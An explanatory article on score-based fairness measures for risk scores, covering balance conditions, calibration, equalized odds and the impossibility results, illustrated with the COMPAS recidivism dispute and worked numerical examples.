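# Score-based fairness measures: balance of expected scores and Bayesian fairness

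## Risk scores, outcomes and groups

Score-based fairness measures are statistical tests that compare risk scores across groups of people, such as black and white defendants or women and men. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely it is that a person has some property the decision maker cannot observe, for example that a defendant will be arrested again or that a patient has a disease. The balance conditions compare the groups' average scores among people with the same true outcome. Bayesian fairness measures take into account that the probabilities behind a score are themselves uncertain, so the fairness of a rule that relies on them is uncertain too. Much of this work goes back to a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts were using to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

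Three symbols are enough for most of what follows. $S$ is the score, a number from 0 to 1 that a model gives a person as the estimated probability of the outcome. $Y$ is the outcome itself, 1 if the person truly has the property and 0 if not. $G$ is the group. People with $Y=1$ make up the positive class and people with $Y=0$ the negative class. "Positive" carries no praise here. In the COMPAS case the positive class consists of the people who reoffended, whereas Hardt, Price and Srebro, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, mostly think of $Y=1$ as the desirable outcome, such as repaying a loan. The base rate of a group is the share of its members who belong to the positive class:

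$$P(Y=1 \mid G=g).$$

Every definition below treats $Y$ as the true outcome, but in practice $Y$ is a recorded outcome. In its study of COMPAS, the news organisation ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) point out in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased* that heavier policing of black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests of black people than of white people who commit the same offence. A difference in recorded base rates can therefore reflect differences in both behaviour and policing, and none of the formulas can separate the two.

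### From a score to a decision

The simplest way to turn a score into a yes-or-no decision $D$ is to pick a threshold $t$ and flag everyone above it:

$$D = 1 \text{ if } S > t, \qquad D = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Lowering the threshold $t$ flags more of the people who will reoffend but also more of those who will not, so choosing $t$ means trading false negatives against false positives.

COMPAS, software sold by Northpointe, reports risk on a scale of 1 to 10 instead of as a probability. It derives its scores from 137 questions, none of them about race. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* puts the threshold at 4, the top of the low range, because medium and high scores draw more interest from supervision agencies than low ones, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners.

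Judges need not apply any threshold, though. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the news story that started the argument, describes the sentencing of Paul Zilly in Wisconsin in 2013 for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. Prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. After looking at Zilly's COMPAS scores, the judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months, and said it would probably have been 18 months from the start without COMPAS. When a judge responds to the score itself, comparing flagged and unflagged people captures only part of the score's effect.

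The counts below are ProPublica's for defendants in Broward County, Florida, scored in 2013 and 2014. "Flagged" means a score above 4.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| All | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The base rate comes to 51% for black defendants (1,901 of 3,696) and 39% for white defendants (966 of 2,454).

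### Error rates and equalized odds

The true positive rate is the share of a group's positive class that the rule flags, and the false positive rate is the share of its negative class that the rule flags:

$$\mathrm{TPR}_g = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=g), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_g = P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=g).$$

The true positive rate is 72% for black defendants (1,369 of 1,901) and 52% for white defendants (505 of 966). The false positive rates are 45% and 23%, respectively. Many authors report the false negative rate, $1-\mathrm{TPR}_g$, instead of the true positive rate. Here the false negative rates are 28% and 48%.

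Hardt and colleagues built a fairness criterion on these rates and named it equalized odds. For any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=a) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=b) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true outcome, the chance of a flag is the same in every group. With a threshold of 4, COMPAS flag rates differ between groups by about 20 percentage points in both outcome classes. A version of the criterion for the score itself requires the whole distribution of $S$ within each class to be the same in every group. A score that meets this version satisfies equalized odds at any threshold shared by all groups.

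Each of these rates is calculated within a single class, so it does not depend on the size of the class. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data, which left too many reoffenders in the sample relative to everyone else. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. The base rates above are probably too high for the same reason, but the error rates are more reliable.

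### Calibration and statistical parity

Calibration turns the question around. It starts from the score and looks at how often the outcome followed. A score is calibrated within groups if, for every group $g$ and every value $v$ that the score takes,

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=v, G=g) = v.$$

If a score is calibrated within groups, 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 belong to the positive class. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a practical reason to want calibration. If a 0.7 meant a higher risk in one group than in another, anyone using the score would have an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

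The COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 are not probabilities, so this equation cannot apply to them as it stands. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a weaker condition that can apply to them, which is that at each score the same share of people reoffend in every group, whatever that share is. She distinguishes this from predictive parity, which concerns only the people above the threshold and requires $P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=g)$ to be equal across groups. Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity. Suppose a calibrated score has just two values above the threshold, 0.6 and 0.9. If 80% of the flagged people in one group score 0.6 and 80% of those in the other score 0.9, then 66% of the flagged people in the first group and 84% in the second belong to the positive class. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) makes the general point that thresholding breaks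 predictive parity even when the scores are the true probabilities.

Statistical parity ignores the true outcomes altogether. It requires

$$E[S \mid G=a] = E[S \mid G=b], \qquad \text{or, for decisions,} \qquad P(D=1 \mid G=a) = P(D=1 \mid G=b),$$

where $E$ stands for the average. Every group gets the same average score, or the same share of flags. In Broward County the shares were 59% and 35%. The criterion has its uses in hiring and admissions, where the law sometimes demands it, but Chouldechova finds it hard to motivate for predicting reoffending and sets it aside. Hardt and colleagues have two complaints. A lender could satisfy it by picking qualified applicants in one group and random people in another, as long as the percentages match. And when base rates differ it rules out even a perfect predictor, since that would flag exactly the positive class and so flag the groups at different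 rates.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that software used to predict future criminals was "biased against blacks", citing its error rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score (45% against 23%). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score (48% against 28%).

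Northpointe replied that the test was equally predictive for both races. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, so a flag was slightly more predictive for black defendants. The company called the unequal errors a natural result of applying an unbiased scoring rule to groups whose scores are distributed differently. This was a defence by predictive parity, though others argued from calibration. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, compared rearrest rates at each risk level and found that 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were rearrested at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium, and 73% and 75% at high. Corbett-Davies and colleagues report that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

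ProPublica and Northpointe could both have the arithmetic right, because they divided the same number by different totals. The 805 black defendants who were flagged and did not reoffend are 45% of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, which is ProPublica's figure. They are 37% of the 2,174 black defendants who were flagged, slightly better than the 41% for white defendants. The two percentages are easy to confuse, and ProPublica itself, in its answer to Northpointe, wrongly described the 45% as a share of "higher risk defendants".

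Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica tested the COMPAS recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although the scales were made for people on supervision after a conviction. This doesn't seem to me to be a question about the statistics, since Broward County did use the scales on people awaiting trial. Flores and colleagues also objected that grouping medium scores with high ones forces a yes-or-no reading on a tool with three levels. But the disparity in error rates doesn't depend on that grouping, since Chouldechova computed the rates at every possible cutoff and found them unequal across the range.

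The remaining disagreement was about whose point of view counts. ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman as saying that a system could be unbiased from the perspective of the person passing sentence and still be biased from the defendant's. A judge knows the score and wants to know what it implies about the outcome, so calibration is the relevant measure. For a defendant who will not reoffend, the relevant measure is the false positive rate, which is the chance of getting a high-risk score anyway.

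Four research teams, working separately, then concluded that one score could not satisfy both sides while rearrest rates differed between groups, according to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. One of the teams, Kleinberg and colleagues, compared average scores instead of error rates, which depend on a threshold that people can dispute. Under their conditions, people who do not reoffend should have the same average score in each group (balance for the negative class), and so should people who do (balance for the positive class).

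### Unknown probabilities, priors and posteriors

All the formulas so far treat their probabilities as known. Hardt and colleagues say that they ignore the effect of finite samples, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the scoring procedure has access to the true share of positives among people with the same recorded features. In practice, anyone who uses these formulas has to estimate the probabilities from data.

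Statisticians disagree about how to describe what is left unknown after that. Suppose that 7 out of 10 people with a certain record reoffended, and let $\theta$ be the unknown long-run rate for people with that record. For a frequentist, $\theta$ is a fixed number and only the sample is random. The frequentist estimates $\theta$ at 0.7 and adds a confidence interval. The procedure that produces the interval would capture the true value in, say, 95% of repeated samples, but it assigns no probability to any particular value of $\theta$. A Bayesian describes the uncertainty with a probability distribution for $\theta$, called the prior before taking the data into account and the posterior afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior $p(\theta \mid \text{data})$ is proportional to $p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)$, so values of $\theta$ that made the data likely gain weight. With a prior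 that spreads its weight evenly between 0 and 1, the posterior has an average of 0.67 and puts a probability of 89% on $\theta$ being above one half. The usual complaint against the method is that a different prior would give different figures, although the influence of most priors fades as data accumulate. The unknown quantity can also be the gap between two groups' false positive rates, or the whole set of probabilities in a model.

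## What equal average scores within each class require

In symbols, balance for the positive class requires, for two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$E[S \mid Y=1, G=a] = E[S \mid Y=1, G=b],$$

and balance for the negative class requires

$$E[S \mid Y=0, G=a] = E[S \mid Y=0, G=b].$$

Below, $m_{1,g}$ is the average score of the positives in group $g$, and $m_{0,g}$ is the average score of its negatives. The balance gap in the positive class is $m_{1,a}-m_{1,b}$, and in the negative class it is $m_{0,a}-m_{0,b}$. A score is balanced if both gaps are zero.

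Kleinberg and colleagues defend the conditions by saying that people who behave alike should get comparable treatment whatever their group. If non-reoffenders in one group score higher than those in another, the higher-scoring group "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". For online advertising, they take balance for the positive class to mean that a woman who wants to see an ad gets the same probability as a man who wants to see it. But the formula only requires the averages for interested women and interested men to be equal, so one interested woman may get 0.2 and another 0.9.

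The name of each condition depends on how an author codes the outcome. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) reports gaps of 0.02 to 0.04 in "balance for the positive class" between black and white people for four models, but its positive class consists of people who did not return to prison. If we replace $Y$ by $1-Y$ and $S$ by $1-S$, the gap in one class becomes a gap of the same size in the other. The coding therefore matters only to someone who requires just one of the two conditions.

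### A calibrated score with two values

Suppose a score is calibrated within each of two groups, A and B, and takes only the values 0.2 and 0.8. Each group has 100 members. In group A, 50 people score 0.2 and 50 score 0.8. In group B, 80 people score 0.2 and 20 score 0.8. Calibration means that, in each group, a fifth of the people who score 0.2 and four fifths of those who score 0.8 belong to the positive class.

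| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives at 0.2 | 10 | 16 |
| Positives at 0.8 | 40 | 16 |
| Negatives at 0.2 | 40 | 64 |
| Negatives at 0.8 | 10 | 4 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |

The average scores of the positives are

$$m_{1,A} = \frac{10(0.2)+40(0.8)}{50} = 0.68, \qquad m_{1,B} = \frac{16(0.2)+16(0.8)}{32} = 0.50,$$

and those of the negatives are

$$m_{0,A} = \frac{40(0.2)+10(0.8)}{50} = 0.32, \qquad m_{0,B} = \frac{64(0.2)+4(0.8)}{68} \approx 0.235.$$

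The gaps are 0.18 in the positive class and about 0.085 in the negative class. If the outcome is reoffending, people in A have higher average risk scores than people in B, both among those who reoffend and among those who don't. This is the pattern ProPublica complained about. Yet a score of 0.8 means the same probability of reoffending in both groups. The gaps arise because 80% of A's positives have the high score and only half of B's do. When base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score always has a gap in at least one class.

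### How balance differs from statistical parity

Statistical parity compares the groups' overall averages. With $p_g$ for the base rate, a group's overall average is a weighted mixture of its two class averages:

$$E[S \mid G=g] = p_g\, m_{1,g} + (1-p_g)\, m_{0,g}.$$

Now take a balanced score, so that both groups have the same class averages $m_1$ and $m_0$. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

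$$E[S \mid G=a] - E[S \mid G=b] = (p_a-p_b)(m_1-m_0).$$

If the base rates differ, the right-hand side is zero only when $m_1=m_0$, meaning that positives and negatives have the same average score. A score with different averages for the two classes therefore can't satisfy both balance conditions and statistical parity. For example, with base rates of 50% and 32% and class averages of 0.7 and 0.2 in both groups, the groups' overall averages differ by 0.09. Kleinberg and colleagues point out this conflict but leave out the exception for $m_1=m_0$. Giving everyone a score of 0.5, for instance, satisfies statistical parity and both balance conditions at any base rates.

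*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves a version for whole distributions. If the base rates differ and the score has the same distribution in both groups, both overall and within each class, then the score carries no information about the outcome. The result for averages is weaker, because a score with equal class averages can still be informative. For example, an admittedly very odd risk score could give 0.5 to every negative, 0 to half of the positives and 1 to the other half, in both groups. All the averages would be 0.5, so statistical parity and balance would hold, but the score would reveal exactly who is positive.

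For a score that isn't balanced, the same subtraction splits the difference in overall averages into parts:

$$E[S \mid G=a] - E[S \mid G=b] = p_a(m_{1,a}-m_{1,b}) + (1-p_a)(m_{0,a}-m_{0,b}) + (p_a-p_b)(m_{1,b}-m_{0,b}).$$

In the example, A's overall average exceeds B's by 0.18 (0.50 against 0.32). The two balance gaps account for about 0.132 of this and the difference in base rates for about 0.048. These shares depend on which group is the reference. Swapping A and B in the formula changes them to about 0.115 and 0.065, so neither 0.048 nor 0.065 should be treated as the true contribution of the base rates.

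When the base rates are equal, balance implies statistical parity. The converse fails because gaps in the two classes can cancel. Suppose half of each group is positive. If positives and negatives average 0.9 and 0.1 in one group and 0.6 and 0.4 in the other, the overall average is 0.5 in both groups. But the first group's positives score 0.3 higher on average than the second's, and its negatives score 0.3 lower.

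### Average scores as error rates

For a score that is always 0 or 1, balance is the same as equalized odds, which concerns yes-or-no decisions. Such a score is itself the prediction, as Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) explain in *Fairness Metrics*. Its average among the negatives is the share of negatives who get a 1, which is the false positive rate, and its average among the positives is the true positive rate.

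Scores between 0 and 1 allow a similar reading if we treat the score as the probability of acting. Suppose a rule flags each person at random with probability $S$, so that someone with a score of 0.3 has a 30% chance of a flag. The false positive rate of this rule in group $g$ is

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=0, G=g) = E[S \mid Y=0, G=g],$$

and its true positive rate is $E[S \mid Y=1, G=g]$. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, define the error rates of randomised classifiers in this way. Balance is thus equalized odds for the randomised rule. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, call the average score of the negatives the generalized false-positive rate, and 1 minus the average score of the positives the generalized false-negative rate. Equality of both rates across groups is what they call probabilistic equalized odds. The names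 have multiplied since. In 2020 Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, introduced "overall balance" for the two conditions together, in the belief that no earlier work had reported the combination.

Few courts would decide bail by lottery, but the average score also has a meaning for ordinary thresholds. A score of 0.7 exceeds every threshold below 0.7, and those thresholds make up 70% of the range from 0 to 1. In general,

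$$S = \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[S>t]\, dt,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[S>t]$ is 1 if the score exceeds $t$ and 0 otherwise. Taking the average over the negatives of group $g$ gives

$$E[S \mid Y=0, G=g] = \int_0^1 P(S>t \mid Y=0, G=g)\, dt = \int_0^1 \mathrm{FPR}_g(t)\, dt.$$

So the average score of the negatives is the false positive rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The average score of the positives is the true positive rate averaged the same way. In the example, every threshold below 0.2 flags everyone, so A's false positive rate is 100%. Between 0.2 and 0.8 it is 20% (10 of 50), and from 0.8 upwards it is zero. The average is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$, as before. For B it is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 4/68 \approx 0.235$.

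This also explains why the randomised rule has the same error rates. If we draw a new threshold for each person uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below the person's score equals the score.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves that when the threshold is drawn uniformly from the score range, the expected loss equals the mean absolute error, the average distance between score and outcome. That distance is $S$ for a negative and $1-S$ for a positive. In group A it averages 0.32 in both classes. In group B it averages 0.50 for the 32 positives and 0.235 for the 68 negatives, which also comes to 0.32 overall. By this measure the score is equally accurate for both groups. The balance gaps arise because the average error is the same for both classes in A but much larger for positives than for negatives in B.

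### Equal averages with unequal errors

Two groups can have the same average rate over all thresholds but different rates at the threshold a decision maker uses. Suppose that all the positives in one group score 0.6, while in another group half of the positives score 0.3 and half score 0.9. Both averages are 0.6, so the positive class is balanced. At a threshold of 0.5, the true positive rate is 100% in the first group and 50% in the second. At a threshold of 0.7, the rates are 0% and 50%. The first group's rate is 50 percentage points higher for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6, and the second group's is 50 points higher between 0.6 and 0.9, so the differences cancel in the average.

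In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (2023), Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann avoid the cancellation by averaging the absolute difference in rates over the thresholds. In this example, the average is 0.30, while the balance gap is zero. They prove that, for a score from 0 to 1, the absolute balance gap never exceeds this average. A large balance gap therefore guarantees a large difference in error rates at some threshold, but the rates can also differ widely when the gap is small.

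If a score has ten possible values, equal distributions within a class require nine separate equations to hold, whereas balance requires only one. The two conditions are equivalent only when the score has two possible values. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, classify balance under "separation", the family of criteria based on the idea that the prediction should be independent of the group once we know the true outcome. Balance is a relaxed member of that family, and full separation implies it.

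Equal error rates at one threshold don't imply balance, either. Makhlouf and colleagues give a hiring example with six women and six men. Applicants who score above 5 get an offer, and the positive class is those who should be hired.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of those who should be hired | 9, 8, 4.5 | 6.2, 6, 2 |
| Scores of those who should not | 8, 4.5, 3.5 | 5.5, 2, 1 |
| Average, should be hired | 7.2 | 4.7 |
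| Average, should not | 5.3 | 2.8 |

Women score about 2.5 points higher in both classes. Makhlouf and colleagues observe that the example still satisfies statistical parity for decisions and gives both sexes the same true positive rate. Among both women and men, two of the three people who should get an offer get one, as does one of the three who shouldn't. The false positive rates are therefore equal too, as is every other measure computed from these counts. But the men who get offers are all close to the cutoff, while the women are far above it. With a cutoff of 7, the same three women would still get offers and no man would. A firm that used the score to set salaries would also treat the two groups very differently, even if its hiring decisions stayed the same.

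Balance can mislead when many people have scores near the decision threshold, because groups with nearly equal class averages can then receive very different decisions. If all the positives of one group score 0.51 and all those of the other 0.49, the balance gap is only 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 flags every positive in the first group and none in the second. Makhlouf and colleagues also warn about scores near the threshold, but their reason is that moving the threshold slightly could change the class averages a lot. As worded, this can't be right, since the averages depend on the true outcomes and the scores, not on any threshold.

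### Balanced scores can be useless

A constant score is always balanced. If everyone gets 0.4, the average is 0.4 in each class of each group. If the groups have the same base rate and the constant equals it, the score is also calibrated, and Kleinberg and colleagues use this case as their example of a score that is both balanced and calibrated. If the base rates differ, a constant score is still balanced but cannot be calibrated within both groups. Scores drawn at random without regard to the person are also balanced.

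Pleiss and colleagues plot each group's score on a plane, with the generalized false-positive rate on one axis and the generalized false-negative rate on the other. A perfect score is at the origin. A constant score of $c$ has rates of $c$ and $1-c$, so all constant scores lie on the diagonal where the two rates sum to 1. Scores below the diagonal do better than chance, and scores above it do worse. In the two-value example, A is at (0.32, 0.32) and B is at about (0.235, 0.50), both below the diagonal. Balance requires the two groups to be at the same point but does not restrict where that point is. Even a score that is wrong about everyone, giving 0 to every positive and 1 to every negative, is balanced, because it puts both groups at (1, 1).

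Balance only compares groups' average scores within each class, so it needs to be used alongside a measure of accuracy. For example, lowering the scores of one group's positives until their average matches the other group's closes the gap in that class without improving the predictions.

### Changing the scale

The size of a balance gap depends on the numbers attached to the risk levels. For a score with two values, $v_0$ and a higher $v_1$, the gap in each class is $v_1-v_0$ times the difference between the groups' flag rates, meaning the shares given the high score. In the two-value example, $v_1-v_0$ is 0.6, and 80% of A's positives and 50% of B's have the high score, so the gap among positives is $0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.18$.

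*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies this to yes-or-no classifiers. It turns the classifier into a score by giving each flagged person the overall share of positives among the flagged, and everyone else the share among the unflagged. Each balance gap is then the difference between groups in true or false positive rates, multiplied by the difference between those two shares. In the Broward County data for black and white defendants together, 62% of the flagged and 32% of the unflagged reoffended. If a flag counts as 1 and its absence as 0, the balance gaps are 0.20 in the positive class and 0.21 in the negative class. If the same flags count as 0.62 and 0.32, both gaps shrink to about 0.06, although the defendants and outcomes haven't changed.

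Multiplying all scores by a constant or adding a constant to them can't create or remove a gap, but other changes of scale can do either. In the earlier example, one group's positives all score 0.6 and the other's score 0.3 or 0.9 in equal numbers, so both average 0.6. A court might instead report risk in deciles, from 1 for the lowest-scoring tenth of defendants to 10 for the highest. If most defendants have low probabilities, 0.3 might fall in decile 5, 0.6 in decile 9 and 0.9 in decile 10. The averages would then be 9 and 7.5, so the scores would no longer be balanced. Converting to deciles can also remove a gap. If one group's positives all score 0.6 and the other's score 0.2 or 0.8 in equal numbers, the averages are 0.6 and 0.5. But if 0.2 falls in decile 4, 0.6 in decile 7 and 0.8 in decile 10, both groups average 7.

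The average over thresholds explains what is going on. Let $h$ be a smooth increasing function that turns each score $S$ into a new score $h(S)$, with $h(0)=0$. Then

$$E[h(S) \mid Y=y, G=g] = \int_0^1 h'(t)\, P(S>t \mid Y=y, G=g)\, dt.$$

Rescaling changes only the weights of the thresholds, giving more weight to those where $h$ is steep. If one group has the higher rate at some thresholds and the lower rate at others, the weights can be chosen to make the gap positive, negative or zero. If one group's rate is higher or equal at every threshold, a strictly increasing rescaling can make the gap arbitrarily small but can't remove or reverse it. Replacing 0.2 and 0.8 in the two-value example with 0.49 and 0.51 cuts the gap among the positives from 0.18 to 0.006. Everyone keeps the same rank, but the score is no longer calibrated.

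Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, warn that a company could exploit this by stretching the parts of its scale where the groups differ little and compressing those where they differ a lot. That would mask a disparity without improving anyone's position. The problem can also arise unintentionally. A logistic regression produces both a probability and the linear term from which it computes the probability, and users can take either as the score. The two rank people identically but can have different balance gaps. Becker and colleagues therefore propose a version of their measure that weights each threshold by how common that score is in the population. This version depends only on people's ranks, so a strictly increasing rescaling doesn't affect it.

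Comparing ranks makes sense if an official works down a list from the top. But ranks discard the distances between scores, and when a lender sets interest rates by estimated risk, those distances affect what people pay. A measure based on ranks would miss part of the resulting gap in payments. It seems best to compute balance on the scale that determines how people are treated, and to choose that scale before looking at the gaps.

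### More than two groups or outcomes

With more than two groups, the average score within each class must be the same in all of them. For $k$ groups that makes $k-1$ equations per class. Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, compare each group with the average for its whole class and allow a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$\bigl|E[S \mid Y=y, G=g] - E[S \mid Y=y]\bigr| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and for } y=0,1.$$

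They call this condition generalized equalized odds. It is the same as balance when $\epsilon=0$. When $\epsilon$ is larger, two groups on opposite sides of the class average can differ by up to $2\epsilon$. Larger groups also pull the class average closer to their own. In the two-value example, the 82 positives have a combined average of 0.61. A's 50 positives average 0.07 above that and B's 32 average 0.11 below it. With a tolerance of 0.08, A would therefore meet the condition and B would not, even though both deviations come from the same gap between the groups.

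An outcome with more than two categories needs one condition per category. If the outcome for a defendant is no new offence, a minor one or a serious one, a single risk score is balanced when its average within each of these three classes is the same in every group. Some models instead give a separate probability for each category, which leaves three average probabilities to compare across groups in each class. Since each person's probabilities sum to 1, comparing two per class is enough, or six in all.

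For a numerical outcome, such as a patient's medical costs, the natural extension is

$$E[S \mid Y=y, G=a] = E[S \mid Y=y, G=b] \quad \text{for every value } y,$$

where $S$ is now the predicted cost. Hardly any two patients have exactly the same costs, so in practice one would have to group them into bands. Wei and colleagues treat only yes-or-no outcomes, but the general form of their constraints compares average scores under conditions that can involve the group, the outcome and a person's other features, so it could accommodate bands as well.

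Wide bands bring back a problem that already exists with two outcomes. Suppose that in both groups the average score is 0.2 for defendants with no new offence, 0.5 for those with a minor one and 0.8 for those with a serious one. The score is balanced with these three classes, but it may not be if minor and serious offences are merged into a single positive class. If half of the reoffenders in one group committed serious offences and only a fifth of those in the other did, the positives average 0.65 in the first group and 0.56 in the second. The gap of 0.09 comes entirely from merging the categories. Makhlouf and colleagues similarly suggest that a difference in real risk scores between racial groups may indicate a difference in the type of crime. Checking this would require recording the type of each new offence, which a yes-or-no label for rearrest leaves out.

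## Why balance and calibration conflict

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be calibrated within two groups and balanced in both classes only if the groups have the same base rate or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. This holds whether an algorithm, a judge or a lottery assigns the scores, with or without using a person's group. In their medical example, a test estimates the risk of carrying a disease, and a larger share of women than men are carriers. If the test is imperfect, at least one of three things must be true: its estimates are skewed for one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates on average than carriers of the other.

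### The proof

Start with a single score value. If 40 members of a group score 0.7, calibration requires 28 of them to belong to the positive class. Their scores also add up to 28, since $40 \times 0.7 = 28$. At every value, then, the sum of the scores equals the number of positives. Adding over all values and dividing by the size of the group gives

$$E[S \mid G=g] = p_g.$$

Now suppose the score is also balanced, so that negatives average $m_0$ and positives average $m_1$ in both groups. The overall average is a mixture of the two class averages, so for each group

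$$(1-p_g)\,m_0 + p_g\,m_1 = p_g.$$

Subtracting group $b$'s equation from group $a$'s leaves

$$(p_a-p_b)(m_1-m_0) = p_a-p_b.$$

If the base rates differ, we can divide by $p_a-p_b$ and get $m_1-m_0=1$. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this is possible only if $m_1=1$ and $m_0=0$. Prediction must then be perfect, with every positive scoring exactly 1 and every negative exactly 0, because a single exception would move the average. If the base rates are equal, the subtraction gives $0=0$, which adds no constraint.

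Pleiss and colleagues make the same argument geometrically. They plot generalized error rates on a plane, where all calibrated scores for a group lie on a line from the origin with slope $(1-p_g)/p_g$, which depends on the group's base rate. Balance requires both groups to be at the same point. If their base rates differ, their lines meet only at the origin, where both error rates are zero.

The proof needs only the groups' average scores to differ by as much as their base rates do, which is a weaker condition than calibration. McNamara (2019) proved the theorem under this condition in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*. A badly calibrated score can meet it, such as one that consists of the group's base rate plus random noise. Smola and Smola credit the weaker condition to a 2024 paper by Rush Stewart and colleagues, but that paper's condition,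 that the gap between average score and base rate is the same in both groups, is equivalent to McNamara's.

Smola and Smola prove a version that also covers scores that are not probabilities, such as those of COMPAS. It replaces calibration with Chouldechova's weaker condition, that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. It also requires the score to have the same distribution in both groups among people who reoffend, and likewise among those who don't. If the base rates differ, the reoffending rate at every score must then be 0 or 1, so the outcome can be predicted perfectly from the score.

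Calibrated scores can give groups with different base rates equal error rates at one chosen threshold, even when the scores are not balanced. Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and a rule flags 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in each. In the first group, 80% of flagged people and 20% of unflagged people are positive. In the second, the shares are 50% and about 6%. If each person's score is the share of positives among people in their group with the same flag status, the scores are calibrated, and any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 reproduces the original flags with equal error rates. But the average score among positives is 0.68 in the first group and 0.41 in the second, so the scores are not balanced. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out exactly when calibrated scores can give equal error rates at a given threshold,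 and they construct such scores from COMPAS.

### How large the gaps are

For a calibrated score, the class averages depend only on the base rate and the spread of the scores. The average score of a group's positives is $E[SY \mid G=g]/p_g$. Among people with the same score $S$, the average of $Y$ is $S$, so $E[SY \mid G=g]$ equals $E[S^2 \mid G=g]$, which is the variance plus $p_g^2$. Writing $V_g$ for the variance of the scores in group $g$, we get

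$$m_{1,g} = p_g + \frac{V_g}{p_g}, \qquad m_{0,g} = p_g - \frac{V_g}{1-p_g}.$$

If calibrated scores have no spread, everyone scores the base rate. As the spread grows, the positives' average score rises above the base rate and the negatives' average falls below it. Pleiss and colleagues give equivalent formulas for these averages in terms of the average squared score.

Let $r_g = m_{1,g}-m_{0,g}$ be the distance between the class averages. For a calibrated score it equals $V_g/\bigl(p_g(1-p_g)\bigr)$. The denominator is the variance of the outcome, so $r_g$ is the share of that variance which the score explains, from 0 for a constant score to 1 for a perfect one. The formulas then become

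$$1-m_{1,g} = (1-p_g)(1-r_g), \qquad m_{0,g} = p_g(1-r_g).$$

If the score explains the same share $r$ in both groups, both balance gaps equal $(p_a-p_b)(1-r)$. With a weak score, both gaps are therefore nearly as large as the difference in base rates.

McNamara's own model allows a check. It is a logistic regression on ProPublica's data that predicts reoffending from age, gender, race and criminal history. These are the results on the 30% of records that McNamara held back for testing:

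| | Black defendants | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| Average score | 55.2% | 40.7% |
| Average score of reoffenders | 61.5% | 47.4% |
| Average score of non-reoffenders | 47.8% | 36.2% |

The average scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders differ by 0.137 for black defendants and 0.112 for other defendants. Given these differences and the base rates, the formulas predict that the two groups' average scores will differ by 0.138 among reoffenders and 0.113 among non-reoffenders. The actual gaps are 0.141 and 0.116. Ordinary calibration and modest accuracy are enough to produce the pattern that ProPublica found in COMPAS.

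When a calibrated score is imperfect, the group with the higher base rate has the higher average score among positives, among negatives, or both. Suppose $a$ has the higher base rate. For $a$'s positives to average no higher than $b$'s, the score must explain a smaller share of the outcome variance in $a$ than in $b$. It would have to explain a larger share for $a$'s negatives to average no higher than $b$'s, so both conditions can't hold at once.

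### Calibration with one balance condition

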